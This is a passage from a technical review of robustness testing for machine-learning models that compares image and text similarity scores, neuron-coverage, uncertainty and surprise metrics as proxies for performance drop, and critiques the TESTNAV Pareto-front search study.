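| Score | Value for identical inputs | Range | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 1 | −1 to 1 | Simple arithmetic on each pair of pictures |
| LPIPS | 0 | 0 upwards | One network run per altered picture |
| KID | About 0 | 0 upwards, with slightly negative estimates | One Inception run per altered picture, then comparisons within and between the sets |
| chrF | 1 | 0 to 1 | Counting runs of characters |
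| BERTScore | 1 | −1 to 1 | One language-model run per altered text, then comparisons between tokens |

LPIPS and KID need as many network runs as the measurement they would replace, so they save time only if the scoring network is faster than the tested model. The choice of scoring network therefore matters. The three that Zhang, Isola and colleagues compared for LPIPS range from 2.8 MB to 58.9 MB but agree with human judgments to a similar degree.

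The number of comparisons in KID grows with the square of the number of pictures. Two sets of 10,000 pictures require 100 million comparisons between the sets alone, each over 2,048 activations. Software usually avoids this by averaging KID over smaller random subsets. SSIM and chrF don't use a neural network, so their computing time rarely matters unless the tested model is tiny.

### Where image scores disagree

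The choice of score can change which alterations count as faithful. Bhardwaj, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, compared LPIPS, MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several resolutions) and their own score, PIM. They trained PIM without human ratings, using pairs of video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart, so that it would keep what the two frames share and discard the rest.

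The first test shifted the reference patches from the LPIPS study by up to five pixels, which should hardly affect human judgements. A two-pixel shift lowered MS-SSIM's agreement with people by more than 7 percentage points, while agreement for LPIPS and PIM stayed almost unchanged. On a stricter task, where people judged whether two patches were the same, the same shift lowered agreement by about 18 points for MS-SSIM, between 3 and 7 for LPIPS, and less than 1 for PIM.

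They then applied the scores to the ImageNet-C corruptions and to two they added, zoom and pixel shift. To put the scores on a common scale, they calculated how much Gaussian noise would give the same score as each corruption. On this scale, zoom was a larger change under MS-SSIM than under LPIPS or PIM, as expected, because MS-SSIM compares fixed positions. Fog was a smaller change under LPIPS than under MS-SSIM or PIM.

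Bhardwaj and colleagues consider LPIPS too insensitive to fog, because people can see even the mildest level at a glance. They suggest that this insensitivity comes from the underlying classifier, which has learned to ignore global changes in lighting. Scaling the activations to length one may also hide some of the fog's effect, since fog lowers contrast and may weaken many activations together. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, and it rests partly on their own visual impressions.

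LPIPS understates how different fog makes a picture look, but the objects in the foggy pictures were still recognisable, so a small distance may be right if the tester wants to know whether the label still holds. The disagreement between LPIPS and MS-SSIM can also change the Pareto front, because a foggy configuration that ranks as highly faithful under LPIPS may rank lower under MS-SSIM and be dominated by another configuration.

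Similarity scores can agree closely with human ratings of resemblance. Gallegati and colleagues asked people to rate degraded pictures against their originals from 1 to 5, and found that the ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with LPIPS and 0.81 with KID. The two versions of their own proposed score reached only 0.83 and 0.81, so the LPIPS result doesn't favor their proposal. The correlations cover five severities and several kinds of picture, and such a wide range tends to raise them. The ratings also measure only resemblance, and a picture can closely resemble its original while missing the one part that matters.

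### When a similar input needs a new label

A black square shows how this happens with SSIM. SSIM is close to 0 in the windows that the square covers and 1 elsewhere, so covering a tenth of a picture gives an average of about 0.9. The average is the same whether the square covers empty sky, which leaves the label correct, or hides the only bird in the picture. In Akbiyik's calibration, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 8 on the 0–255 scale also gives an average of 0.9, though noise that weak would rarely hide anything. Akbiyik concluded that SSIM does not properly capture damage that falls unevenly across a picture.

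KID has a different weakness, which is that it can stay near zero even when every label is wrong. This would happen if a set had equal numbers of dogs and cats and a perturbation turned every dog into a convincing cat and every cat into a convincing dog.

Scores that depend on a network can also fail on pictures that no person would recognise. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) studied FID, a set-level score that uses the same Inception network as KID. They adjusted random noise until its activations matched those of real photographs, and the FID between the noise pictures and ImageNet was only 1.05. Conversely, changes too small to see raised FID from 0 to about 7,900. They did not test KID, but it depends only on the activations, so it would also be low for the noise pictures if their activations match closely enough. Ordinary blur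 and fog are not designed to exploit such weaknesses, so the danger is greater when an algorithm generates the perturbations, particularly if it uses the score as a target.

Small changes can also turn an input into a clear example of another class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to handwritten digits that altered the class people saw but not the tested models' answers. Some of these models were mathematically guaranteed not to change their answers under perturbations of that size. On these inputs, the guarantee ensured a wrong answer because the correct answer had changed.

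Test generators, programs that search for inputs on which a model fails, also produce invalid inputs. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2023) examined five generators on three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors. Automatic validity checkers accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of the accepted inputs no longer had their expected label. For example, an image can still be a readable digit but no longer match the digit in its label. The checkers agreed with people 78% of the time and had more trouble with detailed images.

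### What people can still recognise

The most direct way to find out whether a corrupted picture still fits its label is to ask people to classify it. In their study of visually continuous corruption, Shen and colleagues showed participants each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. They collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals. They measured corruption with VIF (visual information fidelity), which estimates how much of the information a person could extract from the original remains in the corrupted picture. Visual change is 1 − VIF, or 0 if that is negative.

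The point at which human accuracy begins to fall steeply depends on the type of corruption. Human accuracy curves showed no statistically significant difference among four kinds of noise, or among five kinds of blur. The remaining corruptions differed from these families and from each other. A tester could therefore set one VIF limit for all four noises, but the same limit could be too strict or too loose for frost or brightness. VIF also applies only to pixel-level corruptions, so it can't be used to set a limit for zoom or rotation.

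The experiment's short exposure time and its 16 broad categories have opposite effects on where a tester should set the limit. People would probably do better with more time to study the picture, so some labels remain valid beyond the measured turning point. But a participant who recognises a blurred dog gets the answer right, while ImageNet has separate labels for many breeds, and the details that distinguish them can disappear much earlier. A limit based on broad categories may therefore be too lenient for a classifier with 1,000 labels.

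### Invalid inputs on the Pareto front

Invalid labels distort the measured drop. If a perturbation changes the correct answer for 10% of the inputs and the tester keeps the old labels, a model that answers everything correctly will appear to lose 10 percentage points of accuracy. Old labels can also hide a fault. On inputs like those of Tramèr and colleagues, a model that gives the same answer after the correct answer has changed is wrong, but it is scored as correct because its answer matches the old label.

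The Pareto front makes the first error worse because it selects for large drops on similar inputs. A perturbation that reverses meanings through tiny edits has a high fidelity score and causes a large measured drop in any model that processes the edits correctly, so it can push valid perturbations off the front. The configurations that look most useful to the tester are therefore the ones whose drops are most likely to come partly from invalid labels.

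Checking the labels of 50 inputs from each of 30 front configurations by hand takes 1,500 human judgements, compared with 64,800 for all 1,296 configurations. If a tenth of a configuration's labels were wrong, a random sample of 50 inputs would have about a 0.5% chance of containing no wrong labels. When the check finds an invalid configuration, the tester has to remove it and recompute the front, because it may have dominated valid configurations that now belong there.

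## Can coverage, uncertainty or surprise scores replace the measurement?

Coverage, uncertainty and surprise scores are poor replacements for the measured drop. Studies since 2019 have found only weak links between coverage and robustness. Computing any of these scores also requires running the model, and in most perturbation tests that run already gives the drop. Unlike similarity scores, these scores depend on the tested model, so in principle they could distinguish two perturbations that change the inputs equally but harm the model differently.

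### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Programmers use code coverage, the share of a program's statements that a set of tests runs, to judge whether they have tested enough. A test cannot reveal a bug in a statement it never runs. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) argued that code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks. A network's behaviour comes mostly from what it learned in training, and its program code runs much the same for every input. For most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the network's internal units.

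Pei and colleagues therefore counted activated neurons instead of executed code statements. Their example is a network that separates faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, ordinary testing will rarely reveal the error, because few test pictures show red noses. They reasoned that inputs that activate more neurons should expose more of these errors.

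The same example also shows a weakness in the analogy. A picture of a red car and a picture of an ordinary face would together activate both neurons, so coverage would be complete even with no red nose in the test set. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes later criteria that count combinations of neurons within a layer, or paths through several layers. These come closer to covering the red-nose case, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially, which makes some of these criteria impractical for large models.

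### What the coverage scores record

Testers compute coverage for a whole set of inputs. Pei and colleagues introduced NAC, and *DeepGauge* (2018) introduced the other three scores below.

- NAC is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input.
- SNAC is the share of neurons that, for at least one input, exceed the highest activation they reached on the training data.
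- KMNC divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that at least one input reaches.
- TKNC is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, each with activations between 0 and 1 on the training data. A tester runs two clean pictures through the network, then adds fog to both. The activations in this example are invented.

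| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Clean 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Foggy 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Foggy 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

These activations give the following scores:

| Score | Clean pictures | Foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NAC, threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SNAC | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| KMNC, k = 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
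| TKNC, k = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Fog raises SNAC because neuron 3 goes above its training range, lowers KMNC because values outside that range don't count, and leaves NAC and TKNC unchanged. None of the four scores uses the correct labels, so each would be the same whether the network still classified both foggy pictures correctly or got both wrong.

Coverage also combines inputs differently from a performance drop. Accuracy is an average, so one picture in 10,000 hardly affects it, but one odd picture can cover a neuron. Adding inputs never lowers coverage, and a large test set may bring it close to its maximum before the tester perturbs anything. *DeepGini* (2019) also points out that nearly all individual inputs have the same KMNC, because almost every input reaches one section per neuron.

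Coverage can even fall when performance drops the most. If a perturbation turned every picture black, they would all produce the same activations. KMNC could then be at most 1/k, although the classifier would do no better than guessing.

### Uncertainty and surprise

The DeepGini score measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the possible answers:

DeepGini = 1 − Σp²,

where p is the probability of each answer. Two answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.50, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The score equals the chance that two random draws from these probabilities would give different answers.

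A high DeepGini score suggests a likely mistake, but the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. A network scores 0.18 whether it gives a dog picture a 0.9 probability of being a dog or a 0.9 probability of being a cat. If a perturbation made a network confidently wrong on every picture, DeepGini would be low and the perturbation would look harmless.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed the two surprise scores in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018). Both compare an input's activations with those from the training data. LSA estimates the density of the training activations around the input's activations and takes the negative logarithm, so a density of 0.4 gives an LSA of 0.92 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

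DSA is a ratio of two distances between activations, d₁/d₂. The first, d₁, is the distance from the test input to the closest training input in the class that the network predicted. The second, d₂, is the distance from that training input to its nearest neighbour in any other class.

For example, suppose a single neuron has activations of 1, 2 and 3 for the training dogs and 8 and 9 for the training cats. A new dog picture has an activation of 4, and the network classifies it as a dog. The nearest dog is at 3, and the nearest cat to that dog is at 8, so DSA is 1/5 = 0.20. A perturbation then moves the activation to 8.2, and the network classifies the picture as a cat. The nearest cat is now at 8, and the nearest dog to that cat is at 3, so DSA is 0.2/5 = 0.04. The input has become less surprising by this measure, even though the network's answer has changed from right to wrong.

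*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes Kim and colleagues as preferring test inputs that are "sufficiently but not overly surprising". A tester who ranked perturbations by surprise alone, treating the most surprising as the best test, would therefore be using the score in a way they did not propose.

### Coverage and robustness in studies from 2019 to 2022

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits or small colour photographs. They then attacked each classifier with three methods that make small changes to images to cause mistakes, and retrained it separately on the altered images from each method. This gave them 100 networks, including the original 25.

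They used two measures of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates a lower limit on how much an input must change before the network's answer can change, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a network can magnify a change in its input, so a lower value is better.

NAC had Kendall correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score. At −0.29, the network with the higher coverage is the less robust one in about 65% of pairs. NAC had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On the photographs, KMNC, TKNC and LSA also had negative correlations with CLEVER, and only SNAC had a positive one, which was weak. Retraining did not make networks more robust when the attacks on them had added more coverage.

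These results compare networks on the same unaltered pictures. They are evidence against using coverage to judge how robust a network is, but they don't show whether a tester could use it to tell that fog does more harm than blur. CLEVER and the Lipschitz constant also concern worst-case changes, and a network's resistance to those may differ from its resistance to ordinary fog.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) made a more relevant comparison, between a natural test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified. It found no correlation, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022). The 2022 paper also describes a 2020 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, in which taking neuron coverage into account led to fewer test inputs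 instead of more.

In their own experiment, Pavlitskaya and colleagues altered street and indoor scenes and ran a person-detection network on them. They counted an altered picture as a bug if the network's detection score fell to or below a set fraction of its original value. In some runs, they also required the altered picture to have higher coverage than the original. Retraining the network on the bugs improved its performance by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the type of robustness, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

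This experiment is closer to a perturbation test than the comparison of 100 networks is, because it measures performance drops on altered pictures. But Pavlitskaya and colleagues used coverage in addition to the measured drop, so coverage didn't reduce how much they had to measure.

### What the scores were meant to do

One defence of these scores is that their inventors did not design them to estimate a performance drop. Kim and colleagues describe the earlier coverage criteria as measures of how diverse a set of inputs is. DeepGini is meant to choose which unlabelled inputs people should label first. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) cites an industrial case study on using surprise to reduce labelling costs for autonomous driving. In *TESTNAV*, Arif and colleagues use the scores to guide a search over configurations.

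When Pei and colleagues introduced coverage, they warned that high coverage might not produce many errors, so their search also looked for inputs on which several networks disagreed. If one driving network turns left and the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the picture to find this out.

This defence is largely fair, because a weak correlation between NAC and CLEVER provides little evidence about whether DeepGini picks good inputs for labelling. But the defence doesn't help a tester who wants a proxy for the performance drop, and coverage has a mixed record even at choosing inputs. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found coverage neither effective nor efficient for deciding which inputs to test first, although it proposes a competing method.

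### Coverage in language models

The early studies used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage on language models, examining both failure detection and input diversity. It included NAC, SNAC, KMNC and several newer criteria, but not TKNC, DeepGini or the surprise scores. The largest model tested was a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

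The failure-detection test used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, plus two altered sets of the same size. In the first, small changes to letters or words left the model's answers correct. In the second, an attack made similar changes until every answer was wrong. Accuracy is therefore 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, so a good proxy should separate them easily.

The table shows how much coverage increased when Ren and colleagues added each altered set to the originals. Decoder models, such as LLaMA, generate text one token at a time. Encoder models, such as BERT, turn a text into a representation for tasks such as classification.

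| Score | Decoder, answers still right | Decoder, answers wrong | Encoder, answers still right | Encoder, answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| SNAC | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.201 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

SNAC rises by about 0.2 when the tester adds altered texts, whether or not the model fails on them. Across all cases, failures added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless changes did. Many of these differences are statistically significant, including those for SNAC, so coverage does respond to failure, but far less than it responds to new inputs of any kind.

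Two results for decoder models are more favorable to coverage. Failures raised NAC about twice as much as harmless changes did, and they raised causality-aware coverage, a newer criterion based on how neurons influence one another, six times as much. However, the absolute differences are only 0.022 and 0.005, and both shrink in encoder models. A tester comparing two perturbations could easily conclude that one is more harmful when its texts are only more unusual.

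NAC also depends heavily on its threshold. At 0.25, the original texts already activated essentially every neuron in BERT, so no perturbation could raise the score.

The scores did much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared a set of varied texts with sets made by altering a small number of texts many times. Coverage ranked the sets as expected in 44 of 56 cases. For BERT, SNAC was 0.50 on the varied texts and 0.32 on an equally large set of altered copies. In a separate test, they compared a set of texts from one category with an equally large set mixing two categories and with a smaller single-category set. Coverage ranked these sets as expected in 30 of 33 cases.

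These results support using coverage for its original purpose and help explain why it fails as a proxy for measured performance drops. A perturbation test starts from the same inputs for every configuration and is meant to measure how many answers become wrong. A perturbation can cause many errors even when it makes the inputs more alike, and more varied inputs don't necessarily lead to errors.

Coverage helped somewhat in a search for failures. Random changes to texts produced 1,589 failures in 10,000 attempts. When the search kept texts that raised NAC and changed them further, it produced 1,604, a difference small enough to be chance. Using SNAC instead produced 1,801, and combining three coverage scores produced 2,045. This gain is useful for collecting failures, but the search still checks the model's answer for every text it generates.

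Coverage of the prompt's requirements has a clearer link with faults. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) measure how many of the requirements in a programming prompt the unit tests check. On HumanEval, tests written to increase this coverage revealed 49% of the faults in generated programs, compared with 18% for tests written to increase code coverage. Prompt coverage could therefore help make the unit tests used to measure a performance drop more thorough, but it does not predict whether a typing error in the prompt will make the model write a faulty program.

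### Does a score save any work?

When the labels are known, computing a score usually takes more work than measuring accuracy. The model run needed for the score also produces the predictions, so measuring a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 pictures takes only 10,000 more comparisons, each between a prediction and its label. NAC requires checking every neuron for every picture. SNAC and KMNC also need each neuron's range on the training data, although the tester has to find these ranges only once. On handwritten digits, DSA compares each picture with about 6,000 training pictures of the predicted class, so a test set of 10,000 pictures takes about 60 million comparisons, or roughly 78 billion over 1,296 configurations.

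The reported running times also count against the claim that these scores take little computing time. Dong and colleagues spent about 150 hours of GPU time training and retraining their networks, and 4,150 hours computing their 25 metrics. That total includes CLEVER, which is also slow to compute, but they name the coverage criteria as the most time-consuming. Ren and colleagues report that their three-score combination added 265 seconds to the model's own running time for 10,000 classification inputs, and about 7,700 seconds for tasks in which the model writes text. They consider these times practical and expect better engineering to reduce them.

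Coverage and surprise scores also require the model's activations, which a tester cannot read if the developer offers the model only as an online service. Many of the models that are most expensive to test are available only in this way, so testers cannot use these scores where a cheap proxy would be most valuable.

Uncertainty scores save labeling work when the inputs have no labels. A company may have thousands of new road pictures but only enough money to label a few hundred. It can run the network on all of them, sort them by DeepGini score and label the most uncertain ones first. Labeling can take a lot of work in other fields too. Pei and colleagues give the example of suspicious computer files, which even a security professional may have to run in a protected environment before deciding whether they are harmful.

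Sorting inputs by uncertainty finds failures, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of accuracy. Suppose a network is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 unlabelled pictures, and 300 of these errors are among the 500 most uncertain pictures. A tester who labels those 500 will find an error rate of 60%, although the true rate is 10%. To estimate accuracy, the tester should label a random sample or use a method that converts confidence into an estimate.

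A score can also save work when outputs take a lot of effort to check, for example when an expert has to read long answers. Running the model is then only part of the work, and a useful score could show which answers the expert should read first. DeepGini is harder to apply here because a language model gives separate probabilities for each token, so the tester has to decide how to combine them into one score for the answer.

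A tester who computed coverage from the prompt alone could skip part of the model run. Processing a prompt takes much less time than writing a long answer, and for an agent, the tester would avoid most of the steps in the task. But the score would have to predict failures before the model produced any answer. The small differences Ren and colleagues found between harmless and harmful changes give little reason to expect that coverage could do this.

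## What did the direct test of these metrics find?

In *TESTNAV* (August 2026), Arif and colleagues tested seven coverage, uncertainty and surprise scores against the true Pareto front of a four-perturbation test. They concluded that such scores cannot replace a search that measures both degradation and fidelity. The earlier studies of coverage support this conclusion, but this experiment adds less support than the paper suggests. KMNC, one of the seven scores, equalled the full method under one of the two fidelity scores. A search guided only by similarity scores, which don't require running the tested model, also came close to the full method and sometimes beat it.

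### Eight fronts from four benchmarks

Arif and colleagues used four benchmarks, each with four perturbation types at six severity levels.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Model | Perturbations | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | Classify small pictures | 10,000 | CaiT-S36 | Speckle noise, glass blur, brightness, pixelation | 86.7% |
| QQP | Judge whether two questions mean the same | 1,000 | RoBERTa-base | Synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation | 91.2% |
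| HumanEval | Write short programs | 164 | CodeGen-2B-mono | Typing errors, letter case, whitespace, new lines | 23.2% |
| MBPP | Write short programs | 974 | CodeGen-2B-mono | Same as HumanEval | 31.9% |

The severity level means something different on each benchmark. For pictures it follows the ImageNet-C scale, and for question pairs it is the number of edits, from one to five. For programming prompts, it sets the probability of a typing error, which rises from 0.05 at level 1 to 0.25 at level 5. The models are small by current standards. CodeGen-2B-mono, for example, dates from 2022 and has about 2 billion parameters.

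Arif and colleagues measured the drop for all 1,296 configurations on every benchmark. This is the most valuable part of the work because it gives the true front, which is needed to check exactly how much of the front a search has found. They scored fidelity in two ways on each benchmark, which gives eight fronts. The table shows how many perturbation types are active (above level 0) in the configurations on each front.

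| Benchmark and fidelity score | Front size | One active | Two active | Three active | Four active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | 27 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | 27 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| QQP, chrF | 13 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| QQP, BERTScore | 12 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| HumanEval, BERTScore | 17 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
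| MBPP, BERTScore | 30 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| *All configurations* | *1,296* | *20* | *150* | *500* | *625* |

The last row adds up to 1,295 because it leaves out the unperturbed configuration. The fronts seem to leave it out too, although no altered image should match its perfect SSIM.

Single perturbations appear on the fronts far more often than their small number would suggest. With SSIM, 9 of the 20 single perturbations are on the image front, compared with 2 of the 625 configurations that combine all four types. A tester who ran only the single perturbations would find a third of the SSIM front, but only 4 of the 27 configurations on the KID front.

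### Changing the fidelity score changes the front

The two image fronts use the same pictures, model and measured drops, so they differ only because of the fidelity score. Each front contains 27 configurations, but three perturbations are active in 4 of them under SSIM and in 14 under KID. Arif and colleagues don't report how many configurations are on both fronts, but the counts in the table allow at most 17 (4 + 7 + 4 + 2), so each front has at least 10 configurations that the other doesn't.

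Adding another corruption usually lowers SSIM but may hardly affect the network activations that KID compares. This could explain why there are more three-perturbation configurations under KID, although the explanation is untested in the paper.

The choice of fidelity score also matters a lot for code. On HumanEval, 15 of the 20 configurations on the chrF front have three or four active perturbations, compared with 5 of 17 on the BERTScore front. This is probably because chrF, in its usual form, ignores whitespace. Two of the four perturbations only add or remove spaces and new lines, so a configuration can include them to increase the performance drop without lowering its chrF score. CodeBERT, the model behind the BERTScore used for code, does receive spaces and new lines as input.

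A tester therefore has to choose the fidelity score before checking whether a proxy finds the front. A programmer who cares about layout would not consider a prompt full of stray line breaks identical to the original, so the chrF front contains the wrong configurations for that programmer.

### How the search works

The search method, also called TESTNAV, uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates, create new candidates by mixing and altering them, and discard the worst. In TESTNAV, the candidates are configurations:

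1. Draw 110 configurations at random and measure the drop and fidelity of each.
2. Mix the severity levels of pairs of configurations, change some levels at random and round the results to whole levels. This proposes up to 110 configurations.
3. Measure any proposed configuration that is new. For repeats, reuse the stored results.
4. Pool the old and proposed configurations and sort them into ranks. Rank 1 holds those that nothing in the pool dominates. Rank 2 holds those that nothing dominates once rank 1 is removed, and so on.
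5. Fill the next population of 110 from rank 1 downwards. If a rank doesn't fit completely, keep its least crowded members.
6. Go back to step 2 until the search has made 6,480 proposals, five times the number of configurations.

NSGA-II measures crowding by the gap between a configuration's two neighbours in the same rank. It divides the gap in each objective by that objective's range within the rank, then adds the two results. The configurations at either end get an infinite distance, so they always stay.

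The six invented configurations from the second section show how this works. Rank 1 is the front (A, B, C, E and F), and D is in rank 2. For E, the neighbours are C and F, so the crowding distance is

(0.85 − 0.30)/0.65 + (0.60 − 0.30)/0.58 ≈ 1.36.

The same calculation gives 1.15 for C and 0.64 for B. If the next population had room for only three configurations, NSGA-II would keep A, F and E. It would discard C, the failure a tester most wants to find, because crowding distance favors even spacing along the front, regardless of how unexpected a drop is.

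A large population makes this kind of loss unlikely. Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, proved for two artificial problems that NSGA-II never loses a point on the front if the population is at least four times as large as the front. When the population was only as large as the front, it missed about 20% of the front on one problem and 40% on the other in their experiments. TESTNAV's population of 110 is 3.7 to 9.2 times the size of the fronts in the table. TESTNAV also stores every measured configuration, so a configuration that drops out of the population still counts as found.

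### Scoring a search by how early it finds the front

Front recall is the share of the true front that a search has evaluated so far. After u different configurations,

recall(u) = (front members among the first u) / (all front members).

A search that has visited 20 of the 27 members of the SSIM front has a recall of 0.74. Because recall never falls as a search continues, Arif and colleagues measure how soon it rises. They take the area under the curve of recall against u, for u from 1 to 1,296, and scale it to lie between 0 and 1.

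If a search eventually finds the whole front, its area is about 1 minus the average share of configurations it had visited when it found each member. Visiting configurations in random order gives an area of about 0.5. TESTNAV's area of 0.704 on Tiny-ImageNet with SSIM means that it had visited an average of roughly 30% of the configurations, or about 380, when it found each member.

Front recall weights every member equally and gives no credit for near misses. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) describes hypervolume and inverted generational distance as the commonly used measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region dominated by the configurations found so far. Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point on the true front to the nearest point found. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023)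 also uses generational distance, which measures distance in the other direction, from the points found to the true front.

Recall and hypervolume can rank searches differently, and in the example with six configurations, hypervolume is closer to what a robustness tester wants. The full front has a hypervolume of 0.358, measured from zero drop and zero fidelity. A search that misses A and B has a recall of 0.60 but keeps 99% of the hypervolume, because those two configurations cause almost no performance drop. A search that misses only C has a higher recall, 0.80, but loses 24% of the hypervolume.

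A search can also find the whole front and still miss serious failures. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, point out that with two objectives the failures usually fill an area, while the front is only a line along its edge. A configuration with a drop of 0.29 and a fidelity of 0.84 would be nearly as bad a failure as C, but C dominates it, so it would not be on the front even if it came from a different perturbation and had a different cause.

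Sorokin and colleagues compared random search with NSGA-II on a simulated automatic parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits. In the parking test, the searches varied the speeds of the car and a pedestrian and when the pedestrian started walking. They measured how well the tests from each search covered a grid of known failures. For the digits, random search covered the failures better than NSGA-II under all three definitions of failure they tried. For the parking system, random search was better under one definition and equal under the other two. Changes that made NSGA-II's tests more varied narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average but did not close it. These results are compatible with TESTNAV's lead over random search on the image fronts because the two studies set different goals. A tester who wants to find as many causes of failure as possible should be wary of judging a search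 by front recall.

### The seven scores as search objectives

For the proxy test, Arif and colleagues ran searches on Tiny-ImageNet with each of the seven scores as the only objective. They then checked how much of the true front each search had visited.

| What guides the search | Final recall, SSIM front | Final recall, KID front |
|---|---|---|
| Drop and fidelity (TESTNAV) | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| KMNC | 0.900 | 0.993 |
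| LSA | 0.581 | Below 0.993 |
| TKNC | 0.496 | Below 0.993 |

On the SSIM front, the other four scores (NAC, SNAC, DeepGini and DSA) had recall between that of LSA and KMNC. Each search ran ten times from different random starts, so there were 270 front members to find across the ten runs. A recall of 0.993 means finding 268 of them, and KMNC's 0.900 means finding 243.

Final recall depends heavily on how many different configurations a search visits. Random search visits each configuration once, so it always reaches a recall of 1 after a fifth of the 6,480 proposals and would beat TESTNAV by this measure. Even 6,480 random draws with repeats allowed would visit 99.3% of the configurations on average, for an expected recall of 0.993, the same as TESTNAV's. The match is a coincidence, since TESTNAV finds most of the image fronts much sooner than those draws would, but it shows that final recall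 at such a large budget is a poor measure of how well a score guides a search. TKNC may have ended at 0.496 simply because its search kept proposing the same configurations.

Comparing recall after the same number of different configurations would be fairer. Arif and colleagues plot recall this way, but they don't report the area under the curves for the seven scores, although they do for every other search in the paper.

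A search guided only by KMNC doesn't use fidelity, so replacing SSIM with KID doesn't change where it goes. Its recall rises from 0.900 to 0.993 because different configurations count as the front. KMNC may do well because it favours mild perturbations. Activations outside the training range don't count towards it, so maximising it could lead the search towards pictures that still resemble the originals, which include many front members. KMNC would then be a compute-heavy substitute for fidelity, and its high recall would not mean that it tracks the drop.

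A more serious problem with the design is that a perfect proxy for the drop would fail the test. It would rank the configurations exactly as the measured drop does, so the search would follow the same path. Arif and colleagues ran that search, with degradation as the only objective, on all four benchmarks. The area under its recall curve was between 0.185 and 0.384, which is worse than random order, because the search concentrates on heavily damaged inputs and neglects the faithful end of the front. LSA and TKNC could therefore have low recall because they track the drop well, or because they don't track it at all.

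Arif and colleagues ask whether a single score can replace the whole trade-off between fidelity and performance drop. Their test is reasonable for that question, though a single score has little chance of representing two conflicting objectives. But a tester who already has a fidelity score only needs to replace the drop. To test that, Arif and colleagues could have kept fidelity as one objective, used each score instead of the drop as the other, and compared the resulting front with the true one.

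### Searching by fidelity alone

Arif and colleagues also ran a search with fidelity as the only objective. The area under its curve ranged from 0.612 to 0.771 across the eight comparisons, and they describe it as within 0.085 of TESTNAV. Its best result was higher than TESTNAV's best, 0.730, so it must have beaten TESTNAV at least once. Removing the performance drop therefore made little difference and helped in at least one case, though the results varied more between runs. Removing fidelity clearly reduced recovery of the front, but Arif and colleagues conclude that removing either objective does.

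Similarity scores are also input-level metrics in the broader sense, and they indicated where the front lies nearly as well as a search that measured the performance drop at every step. This complicates the conclusion about input-level metrics.

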